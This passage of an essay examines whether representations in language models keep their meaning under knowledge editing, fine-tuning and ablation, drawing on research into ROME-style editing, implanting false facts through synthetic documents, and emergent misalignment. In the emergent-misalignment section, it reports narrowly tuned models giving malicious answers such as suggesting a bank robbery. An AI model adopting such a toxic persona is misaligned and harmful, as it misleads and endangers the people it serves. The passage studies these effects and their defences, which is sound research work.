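| the new fact combined with a fact about Rome | the river through the tower's city is the Tiber | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| the new fact combined with a fact about something else | the restaurant inside the tower is now in Rome | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| a fact about the tower that should stay the same | the tower opened in 1889 | 37.6% | 39.1% |

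The first three rows show that edits changed too few of the related facts that should have changed. The last row shows that edits also damaged facts that should have stayed the same, with the models failing on more than 60% of the questions about them. This is much worse than Meng and colleagues' results for neighbouring subjects, and the way ROME works suggests a reason. Its key identifies the subject but not the question, so a question about when the tower opened can receive the same push towards Rome as a question about its city.

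Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models and found the old answer in only 20 to 27% of them. In the rest, the model gave a different wrong answer, wrote something irrelevant or said that the answer was unknown. Logical consequences were especially hard to get right when the edited fact was about a well-known subject. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME got 53.8% of them right for random facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject, so more have to change.

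They also tried leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with an instruction to imagine that the new fact was true. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. Since the weights stayed the same, even a holist can say that every direction kept its meaning, although the model drew more of the right conclusions. So a new fact can have its proper consequences without any change of meaning. A missing consequence is also not evidence for localism, because a model's representation of Italy may mean the same whether or not the model infers that the tower is there.

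These models are now old. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran part of the benchmark on LLaDA and Dream, newer models that fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA got 33% of the logical consequences right across nine edits, and Dream got 50% across eight, but these are too few edits to show whether newer models do better.

### Damage to entities that nobody edited

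In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) looked for damage inside a network. They trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities. They arranged the entities in a circle in three different random orders, and for each order the model learned which entities were one, two, three or four places away from a given entity in either direction. It recalled between 94 and 99% of these facts. When they plotted its representations of the entities for one relation, the points formed a ring in the right order.

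They then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour in one circle. ROME used facts from a second circle to limit side effects, and the third circle was used only for testing. The orders were independent, so the edit implied nothing about the second or third circle, and any loss of accuracy there was damage. When the false neighbour was one place from the true one, accuracy in the second circle fell by only 1.9 points. It fell by 66.7 points at two places and by 75.5 at three. Accuracy fell by about 22 points in all three circles even when the edit corrected a fact the model had learned wrongly.

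Nishi and colleagues measured the distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before the edit, $D_\varnothing$, and after it, $D_*$:

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert}$$

The average rose from about 1.8 for the smallest false moves to about 28 for the largest. A large $R$ doesn't by itself show that the ring broke up, because an edit that made every distance 29 times as long would give an $R$ of 28 and leave the ring's shape intact. The plots, however, do show the ring breaking up as accuracy falls. Among the corrective edits, $R$ also accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

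A single edit disturbed thousands of facts, but the damage did not follow the inferential connections through which a holist expects meanings to change. With a false neighbour three places away, accuracy fell by 77.1 points in the edited circle and by 75.5 and 76.1 in the other two. A more likely explanation than holism is that all three circles depended on the same weights. A holist could reply that the circles have the same members, so every relation contributes to what the model's representation of each member means. This reply would be stronger if accuracy had fallen more on facts with a closer logical connection to the edit.

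Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B, whose representations of the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to teach it false calendar facts, for example that August comes eight months after January. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. However, each version of the model received 36 edits covering all twelve months. Every month in the distorted ring had therefore been edited, so only the reasoning test shows damage beyond the edited months.

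In language models, too, an edit can affect facts with no obvious connection to it. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts which facts an edit will disturb from how much their internal representations overlap. On average, its predictions had a 62.2% higher correlation with the observed effects than those of an earlier method. This gain is relative, so the correlation could have risen from 0.3 to 0.49, for example. Still, it suggests that part of the spread depends on where the network happens to represent facts (the vehicles) rather than on what those facts mean (the contents).

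Newer methods try to prevent such damage. AlphaEdit removes the part of a weight change $\Delta W$ that would act on directions that existing keys use heavily. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this as multiplying the change by a projection:

$$\Delta W_{\text{AE}} = \Delta W\,P, \qquad P = I - UU^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are the heavily used directions. If another subject's key lies along them, $Pk$ is close to zero and the edit barely changes the output for that subject. But the edit is also weaker if the edited subject's own key lies partly along them. Suppose existing keys mostly use the first of two dimensions and the Eiffel Tower's key is (0.8, 0.6). The projection leaves only (0, 0.6), so a simple rank-one edit produces 0.6², or 36%, of the intended change.

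The protection is also incomplete, because existing keys usually make at least some use of every direction. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), the disturbance to old knowledge in Llama 3 8B grew as edits accumulated, and was often greater than with MEMIT. Even perfect protection would also preserve facts that ought to change, such as the city of the restaurant inside the tower.

### A new belief or a new response

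A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still places it in France may have learned a new response without acquiring a new belief. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in nine recent editing methods. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models then complete both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The result is much the same if the edit itself uses the negated sentence.

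All nine methods failed the negation test on all four datasets. They also did much worse when the model had to say whether the new fact was true or false. Liu and colleagues suspect that editing creates a shortcut from the name to the new word that bypasses the words between them. The negation test supports this only if the unedited models complete negated sentences sensibly, since otherwise the edit may not be what caused the failure.

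Edited models also assign unusually high probabilities to their new facts. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports averages of 98 to 99% with AlphaEdit and another method, far higher than for facts that models learn in ordinary training. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that edits work through this overconfidence. They think the edited layer sends such a strong signal that later layers attend to it too much, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

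To test whether an edited model still holds the old answer, researchers trained masks that set some of the weights in an edited matrix to zero. For each of three models, they trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits and another on MEMIT edits. The masks removed between 4.5 and 15.3% of the weights in a layer. On edits not used in training, masking made the old answer more probable than the new one in 68 to 82% of cases, up from at most 7% before. The masks could not have stored the old answers to facts they had never been trained on, so that information must have survived elsewhere in the models.

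Old knowledge can remain after a ROME edit because ROME changes only one layer, and a model may hold the same fact in several. The old knowledge can still affect what a model says. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) shows that carefully worded prompts can make an edited model return to its original answer.

Inferential role theories explain why such an edit seems to fall short of changing a belief. A state that produces "Rome" but does not lead to "Italy", or to rejecting "the tower is not in Rome", has little of the role a belief about the tower's location would have. A molecularist can treat failing the negation test as more serious than failing the two-step questions, because someone can believe that the tower is in Rome without knowing which river runs through Rome, but it is hard to see how they could believe it while accepting its negation.

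A localist can agree that the edit did not produce a proper belief without saying that any meaning has changed. If the edited model still infers that the Colosseum is in Italy because it is in Rome, its representation of Rome is presumably intact. The edit has failed to connect the Eiffel Tower to that representation properly.

### What ought to follow

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that it is often unclear which answers an edit should change, because there is no agreed standard for how a rational believer should revise beliefs. If someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian or that both come from somewhere else. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome raises the same problem. Engineers may have moved it there, in which case it still stood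 in Paris in 1889. Alternatively, Gustave Eiffel's company may have built it in Rome to begin with, or Rome may be in France.

A one-sentence edit does not settle which of these stories is meant. An answer that counts as damage under one story may be a required consequence of another. This is Quine's point about evidence, but one can accept it without accepting holism about meaning, because "Rome" and "Eiffel Tower" can mean the same in all three stories.

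Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that can be edited. A model trained on text by many authors may represent what different people believe, and an edit does not specify whose belief should change. Learning to predict text from a fixed collection also does not teach a model how to revise its beliefs. We therefore have little reason to expect a few training steps on one sentence to have the effects of a rational change of mind.

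To get a clear standard, they built an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where people studied affects what job they probably have. They trained a small transformer on 204 million tokens about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model calculates the probability that person $s$ has job $j$ by considering every place $u$ where they might have studied:

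$$P(j \mid s) = \sum_u P(j \mid u)\,P(u \mid s)$$

Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone studied at a university where 60% of graduates become politicians, and 5% likely that they studied at a film school where 2% do. The probability that they are a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.57.

The edits almost always produced the new fact, but when that fact should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the transformer agreed with the Bayesian model only 1% of the time. Its accuracy on questions about other people hardly changed. Together, these results are nearly the opposite of what Nishi and colleagues found. The transformer had only 83 million parameters and had not properly learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean, so a larger model might do better. Hase and colleagues also used a restricted form of fine-tuning instead of ROME,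 which may have affected the amount of damage.

### Facts implanted through documents

A newer method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on thousands of documents written as if a false fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared it with AlphaEdit and persuasive prompts. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they had another language model write material such as news articles and textbook passages, then trained on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without precautions such as this mixing, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

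One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues gave models tasks that depend on this fact indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. After document training or with a persuasive prompt, models usually responded to such tasks in line with the false fact across all 24 facts, though less often for the most absurd ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce this effect.

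The model may not have inferred all of this required change itself. The documents were based on detailed descriptions that included the fact's possible implications, so some of them may have stated the consequences outright. Slocum and colleagues also found that the variety of the documents was a major reason the facts affected other answers. This fits inferential role theories quite well, because the training supplied many of a belief's connections as well as the sentence that expresses it, but it also makes the method less like changing a single belief.

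Document training produced the most stable results when models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had been trained on something false, or had another model argue against the implanted fact over four turns. Models given persuasive prompts often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was absurd. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents while the relevant fact appeared in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the fact under repeated challenges more easily than those with ordinary document training.

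Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the edited models to distinguish true from false statements about general knowledge. For most of the facts implanted through documents, the probes classified the false fact as true and the original as false. If the probe's direction represents truth, the network now misrepresents the temperature for baking cakes, but if it represents what the model accepts, the direction is working correctly. A localist who looks only at what activates the direction has some reason to prefer the second interpretation.

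A stricter test gave a more mixed result. In a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, new probes could identify most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that this does not prove the model disbelieved those facts, because the probes may have detected quirks of the documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

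Facts that contradict basic science were the hardest to implant. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that contained the law, it identified the law as false. A holist who requires a belief to have its whole role would say the model does not believe the false law. On Bilgrami's view, what the model means by "gravity" may differ between solving a problem and checking a text. A localist can say that the model's representation of gravity stands for the same force in both tasks, and that the model is inconsistent about how that force behaves.

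## Why training on a narrow task can change behaviour widely

Editing one fact can damage logically unrelated ones, and the result is usually a wrong or irrelevant answer. Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes causes what looks more like a change of character. Some explanations of this change don't require any meaning to change, though a holist might take it as a sign that meanings have changed throughout the network.

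### Bad advice and old bird names

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and published a version of the work in *Nature* in 2026.

Narrow training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then asked each copy 44 questions that might bring out misbehaviour. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model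 broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security. A second language model classified 17 to 35% of the tuned models' answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned. For copies trained on good answers in the same fields, the figure was at most 0.4%.

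Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code by training it on secure code for 35 steps, four examples at a time. This suggests that the effect is easy to reverse, but later work gives a reason for caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and to stay well behaved afterwards, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Some apparent changes in values may therefore depend on superficial properties of the training data, such as answer length.

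*Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, mentions a stranger case, which Betley and a different group of colleagues reported in 2025 as "weird generalization". Training a model to use archaic names for birds can make it adopt a nineteenth-century persona, which changes its answers on other subjects. A person who used such names might well be from the nineteenth century, but the training only required the model to learn the names.

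### Why changing one output changes others

Awasthi and colleagues prove that under certain conditions some spillover is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns how gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's weights. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the output for input $x$ of a model with weights $\theta$, the Jacobian

$$J_x = \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

lists how much that output would change per small change in each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights along combinations of the Jacobians for the training examples. The set of all such combinations, calculated at the start of fine-tuning, is the fine-tuning tangent space.

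In a linear model, where $f_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot x$, the Jacobian for an input is the input itself. Suppose such a model has two weights, and a developer trains it to raise its output by 1 for the input (1, 0). The only direction in the tangent space is (1, 0), so training adds 1 to the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. Although the developer didn't train the model on (0.6, 0.8), its output for that input rises by 0.6, while its output for (0, 1) stays the same.

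Adding (1, −0.75) to the weights would also have raised the output for (1, 0) by 1, without affecting (0.6, 0.8). Gradient descent doesn't find this solution because no training example produces a gradient on the second weight. Keeping the weights close to their old values would not have helped, since this change has a length of 1.25 instead of 1. It would also have lowered the output for (0, 1) by 0.75.

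To generalise this, Awasthi and colleagues measure spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs for some other set of inputs. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weights, each output of a linear model changes by $J_x\Delta$, so

$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[(J_x\Delta)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top K \Delta, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J_x^\top J_x\right]$$

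The tangent-space overlap, $\gamma$, measures how far these other outputs must change when the weights move within the fine-tuning tangent space $T$:

$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v \in T,\; v \neq 0} \frac{v^\top K v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

It takes the most favourable case, the direction in $T$ that disturbs the other outputs least. Since $\Delta$ lies in $T$, the spillover is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. The weights also have to move far enough to fit the training examples. Let $r$ be the list of changes that training must produce in the outputs for those examples, and $\sigma$ the largest change that a weight change of length 1 can produce in them. Then $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is at least $\lVert r\rVert/\sigma$, and

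$$\text{Spill} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Awasthi and colleagues leave out the factor of ½ in their version of this derivation, which doesn't affect the argument. If every other input is (0.6, 0.8), then $\gamma$ is 0.6, $\lVert r\rVert$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, and the formula gives 0.18, exactly the spillover in the example (half of 0.6²). If every other input is (0, 1), the overlap is zero and the formula doesn't guarantee any spillover.

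In a non-linear network, the Jacobians themselves change as the weights move. Awasthi and colleagues show that if the required change is small enough, the weights stay near their starting values and move almost entirely within the original tangent space. The same bound then holds with some other constant $c$ in place of ½:

$$\text{Spill} \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

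In words, the guaranteed spillover grows with the square of the overlap and with the square of the change that the developer trains in.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models on two groups of artificial inputs, then fine-tuned them on changed answers for a few examples from one group. The inputs in each group lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the two subspaces shared, from none to all. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover onto the other group rose from 0.003 with no shared directions to 0.156 with identical subspaces in a linear model, and from 0.006 to 0.149 in a model with one attention layer. Penalising changes to the weights made them change less, but spillover was still large when the subspaces overlapped heavily.

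In another test, spillover grew as Awasthi and colleagues moved the second group of inputs further from the fine-tuning examples. They take this as evidence that closeness between inputs doesn't explain spillover. For the linear model, the growth is unsurprising, because they moved the inputs away by making them larger, and doubling an input doubles the change in its output.

The theorem may explain little about language models. It assumes very few training examples and a squared-error loss, which language models don't usually minimise. The overlap depends on the least disruptive direction in the tangent space, so adding examples can only lower it. With thousands of long answers, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, the guaranteed spillover could be close to zero even if the actual spillover is large. Awasthi and colleagues tested only linear and simple non-linear models, and they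 say language models need a more detailed study.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifted language models' activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on the evaluation prompts. This suggests that training on one kind of prompt pushes a model's response to others in a similar direction, although the finding concerns activations, not Jacobians.

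The theorem also puts a lower limit on how much the outputs change, but doesn't specify how they change. It therefore can't explain why training on bad advice makes a model malicious rather than just erratic, or why training on old bird names makes it answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the century those names come from.

Spillover of this kind can happen without any change of meaning. In the two-weight example, we can treat the input's two coordinates as representations and the weights as their reader. Training changed only the reader, as in the medical example. The output changed for almost every input, but a forward-looking localist would say that both coordinates mean what they did before. Only a strict holist would say that both meanings have changed.

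### Personas that were already there

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the form the misbehaviour takes. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for part of its original training text. They then compared how active each latent was on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and tried steering with the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds to prompts designed to get round a model's safety training by giving the model a role to play. Steering the original GPT-4o along this latent's direction produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models the opposite way suppressed them. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm.

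On this account, GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, some of them unpleasant. Strengthening an unpleasant character makes bad advice more likely, which reduces the error on the fine-tuning data. But the character does many things besides giving bad advice about cars. Training on the old bird names could work the same way if the model has a direction for nineteenth-century writing. Strengthening that direction would make the old names more likely, but would also affect much else.

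If narrow training changed the activity of a persona direction, the breadth of the effect would be much less puzzling. Many parts of the network probably use that direction, so a single change in its activity could alter answers on every subject without changing the meaning of any representation, including the persona.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. This is further evidence that the persona existed before fine-tuning, because a score carries far less information than a written answer, and scores alone seem unlikely to have taught the model a detailed character from scratch. Some of these models also wrote out their reasoning, which occasionally described the model as having a "bad boy" persona.

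Vetter and colleagues found similar latents in their four models, but only about 20% of the candidates they had chosen as suspicious could cause misalignment when used for steering. The most effective, a latent for jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. They also steered three of the models with random latents from the 200 whose activity had risen most, and these almost never caused coherent misalignment. How much a latent's activity had risen didn't predict how well it worked for steering, so most of the changes inside the tuned models apparently have little to do with the misbehaviour.

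They also report that only 7 to 27% of latents changed their average activity. The share may be low mostly because there were few prompts, rather than because fine-tuning affects a limited part of the network. A latent that is inactive on every prompt in both models can't show a change. The autoencoder for Llama has about 131,000 latents, of which about 64 can be active on each token. If the 44 prompts averaged 20 tokens, they could activate at most about 56,000 latents, or 43%, and probably far fewer, since many latents would be active more than once. The latents that changed may therefore be most of those that the prompts activated.

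Different fine-tuning datasets also seem to act on the same parts of a model. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who calculated the average difference between a model's activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction from several other misaligned models made them behave better. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models.

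The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers before and after Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of its top five heads with the output the original model's heads would have produced. The last column gives the average for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
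| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their output from one tuned model into another restored 59% to 119% of their effect on which of two prepared answers the model preferred. These figures come from only nine prompts, and both answers to each came from the medical model.

One would expect this convergence if all three datasets strengthened something the original model already had. But the three models started from the same weights and were trained on similar kinds of bad advice, so training might instead have created the same new thing in the same place in each model.

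### Training content that turns up everywhere

Other evidence supports a different account, in which fine-tuning ties the trained content to previously unrelated things. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly tuned models, six of which showed emergent misalignment. The researchers ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference between their activations on the first five tokens. The differences reflected the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, a method that translates activations into words gave "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers used the difference to steer that model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

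A language model that received this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the fine-tuned models. So these models carry traces of their fine-tuning topic, such as finance or cake baking, whatever text they process.

If fine-tuning raised a finance direction's readings by the same amount on every text, the direction would still separate financial texts from others, just as the cat latent could still separate cats from dogs after all its readings dropped equally. A localist can therefore say that the direction still stands for finance, even if the parts of the network that read it now respond to every text as they would to a financial one. One could instead say that "finance" and everything else have become connected, and so have both changed in meaning, but a constant shift does not require that conclusion.

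The localist would only have to say that the direction had lost its meaning if its readings on other texts rose to match those on financial texts. The average difference between two models on unrelated text can't show whether this has happened, because it doesn't include the financial texts.

The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, caused by training examples that all share a subject. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, although the model sometimes then learned its task less well. The researchers also warn that narrowly tuned models may be poor guides to the effects of broader fine-tuning, such as training a model for chat. The same warning applies to research on emergent misalignment, which has mostly studied narrowly tuned models.

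### Whether a persona still responds to the same things

According to the persona account, the toxic persona latent has kept its meaning and is only more active. Higher average activity on 44 questions is not enough to establish this, because the claim is about what activates the latent. Researchers labelled it from quotations and role-playing prompts. If it is now active when someone innocently asks how to make money quickly, it has started to respond to something new.

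As with the cat neuron that began to fire on foxes in daylight, a localist could say that the latent's meaning has widened or that the latent is now wrong more often. A third possibility is that the latent may always have stood for something like "the next words belong to a toxic character". This was true of the novels and forum posts in the original training data, and it is true again when a misaligned model is about to recommend robbing a bank. On this reading, the latent has kept its meaning and isn't mistaken. This reading also fits the steering results best, because the latent causes the toxic words it stands for. But it makes the latent more like a "refuse" direction than like "cat", because its content depends partly on its effects.

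Choosing between these descriptions would require comparing the latent's readings on the same texts in both models, as with the refusal latents. If villains' speeches no longer produced higher readings than ordinary stories in the tuned model, "persona" would no longer describe what the latent tracks, regardless of how steering with it affected the model's behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the latents that cause misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. One possible explanation is that the model can already identify which character is speaking in a story about a villain, so it can predict the text without changing its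 usual character. An ordinary question gives no sign that a bad answer will follow, so the model can predict that answer better only by changing how it responds to ordinary questions.

### Confining a change during training

If a few persona latents cause emergent misalignment, a developer might prevent it by stopping them from becoming more active. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They chose 20 latents in the twentieth of its 32 layers that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. While fine-tuning on bad financial advice, they ran the original model on the same text. For each latent associated with misalignment, they added a penalty proportional to

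$$\max\left(0,\; z^{\text{tuned}} - z^{\text{original}}\right)^2$$

where $z$ is the latent's activity. A latent could become less active at no cost, but not more active. (For latents that tend to weaken in misaligned models, the penalty worked the other way round.)

Without the penalty, 40% of the tuned model's answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the bad advice was about other subjects, by an average of 93% across six fields at one setting. Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning also constrains a model's representations during training, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu distinguish their method from ones that specify the unwanted concepts in advance.

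The misalignment came back when the researchers trained the model for longer. They considered three explanations. The latents might have changed their meanings, so that the penalty no longer applied to what it was meant to target. Earlier layers might have learned to produce the misalignment through other directions in layer 20. Or later layers might have learned to produce it independently of layer 20.

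Freezing the later layers didn't stop the misalignment from returning, which counts against the last explanation. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the model's layer 20 activations with the original model's as it generated each word, the misaligned answers disappeared. They searched layer 20 again and found new latents that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising these together with the old ones kept misalignment lower during long training. They conclude that the model had mostly switched to other directions.

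Their argument that the latents kept their meanings is weaker. They cite earlier findings that latents keep their functions when a base model becomes a chat model, and they checked that the autoencoder could still reconstruct layer 20's activations accurately. But accurate reconstruction only shows that the autoencoder's dictionary of latents still works as a whole. Galichin and colleagues found that old dictionaries could describe chat models well even though different latents were active on the same tokens. The better argument is that the search procedure also tests latents on the original model. If the new latents passed that test, they could already cause misalignment before any training, so training did not need to give old directions new meanings. In either case, the method limited what 20 latents did for a while, and other latents came to carry the same content.

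Other methods don't intervene directly on the model's internals. One penalises the tuned model whenever its predictions differ from the original model's. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that this greatly reduced misalignment but also prevented the model from learning tasks that required it to interpret a problem differently from usual. Mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the training data did better overall.

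The linear example shows why mixing in safety examples can work and what it might miss. If the developer trains the model to raise its output for (1, 0) by 1 and keep its output for (0.6, 0.8) the same, the only solution is to add (1, −0.75) to the weights. This lowers the output for (0, 1) by 0.75, whereas training on (1, 0) alone left that output unchanged. Safety examples similarly protect behaviour on questions like the ones they contain, but a test on such questions won't detect changes elsewhere.

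An easier method is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without the instruction, the trained models showed almost no emergent misalignment. This fits the explanation suggested above for villain stories, since the instruction already supplies the character and training would do less to make it the default. In another 2025 paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, researchers applied the method to harmless traits. They trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, while instructing it to be brief. Without the instruction, the model was almost as playful as one trained normally, but its answers were hardly any briefer than before training.

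Inoculation confines behaviour to a context without removing what the model has learned. Telling the inoculated coding models "You are evil" brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, and even telling them that they wrote secure code had some effect. The models had evidently learned to connect code with malice during training, although this didn't show in their default behaviour. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), adding training examples in which the model reports on itself makes prompts similar to the inoculation prompt trigger less misalignment.

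Gradient routing is a training method meant to control where a network stores what it learns. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of the weight updates from chosen training data, so that these data can change only a chosen part of the network. In one experiment, they trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could affect only how the network used the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 could affect only how it used the other 16. Afterwards, a separate network could reconstruct images of 5 to 9 from the last 16 numbers, but it produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

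They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters from scratch. Whenever the next word was "California", only the first entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 could receive updates. Adding a number to that entry then made the model write about California, so the representation was where they had intended. But its meaning was broader than "California", the only word they had routed there. The words whose output directions lay closest to the entry were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida".

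Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and regard it as an advantage, because a developer who wants to isolate dangerous knowledge can rarely label all of it. But it also makes it harder to change one meaning without affecting its neighbours. The text from which the model learned about Oregon could update any part of the network, yet some of what the model learned still ended up in the entry set aside for California.

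## Whether a representation keeps its meaning when a component is removed or the context changes

Fine-tuning and editing change weights, so they can change what any component computes. Switching off part of a trained network, or changing only the text before a question, does not change the functions that the remaining components compute from their inputs. If their representations still change in meaning, the cause must be their relations to the other parts in use.

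### Switching off a head or a layer

An attention layer has several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. To switch off a head or a whole layer, researchers usually replace its output with its output on an unrelated text. Replacing it with zeros could give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive.

They then measure what happens to the score, or logit, that the model gives the correct next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can calculate how much each component adds to this score by itself, which is called its direct effect. If no later component responded to the removal, the score would fall by exactly the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

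$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the removed component's direct effect. In their example, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up 60% of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and measured how much later layers compensated, using 1,209 factual prompts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. When they removed layers in the middle of the network, later components restored about 70% of the lost score on average.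 This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout was the cause.

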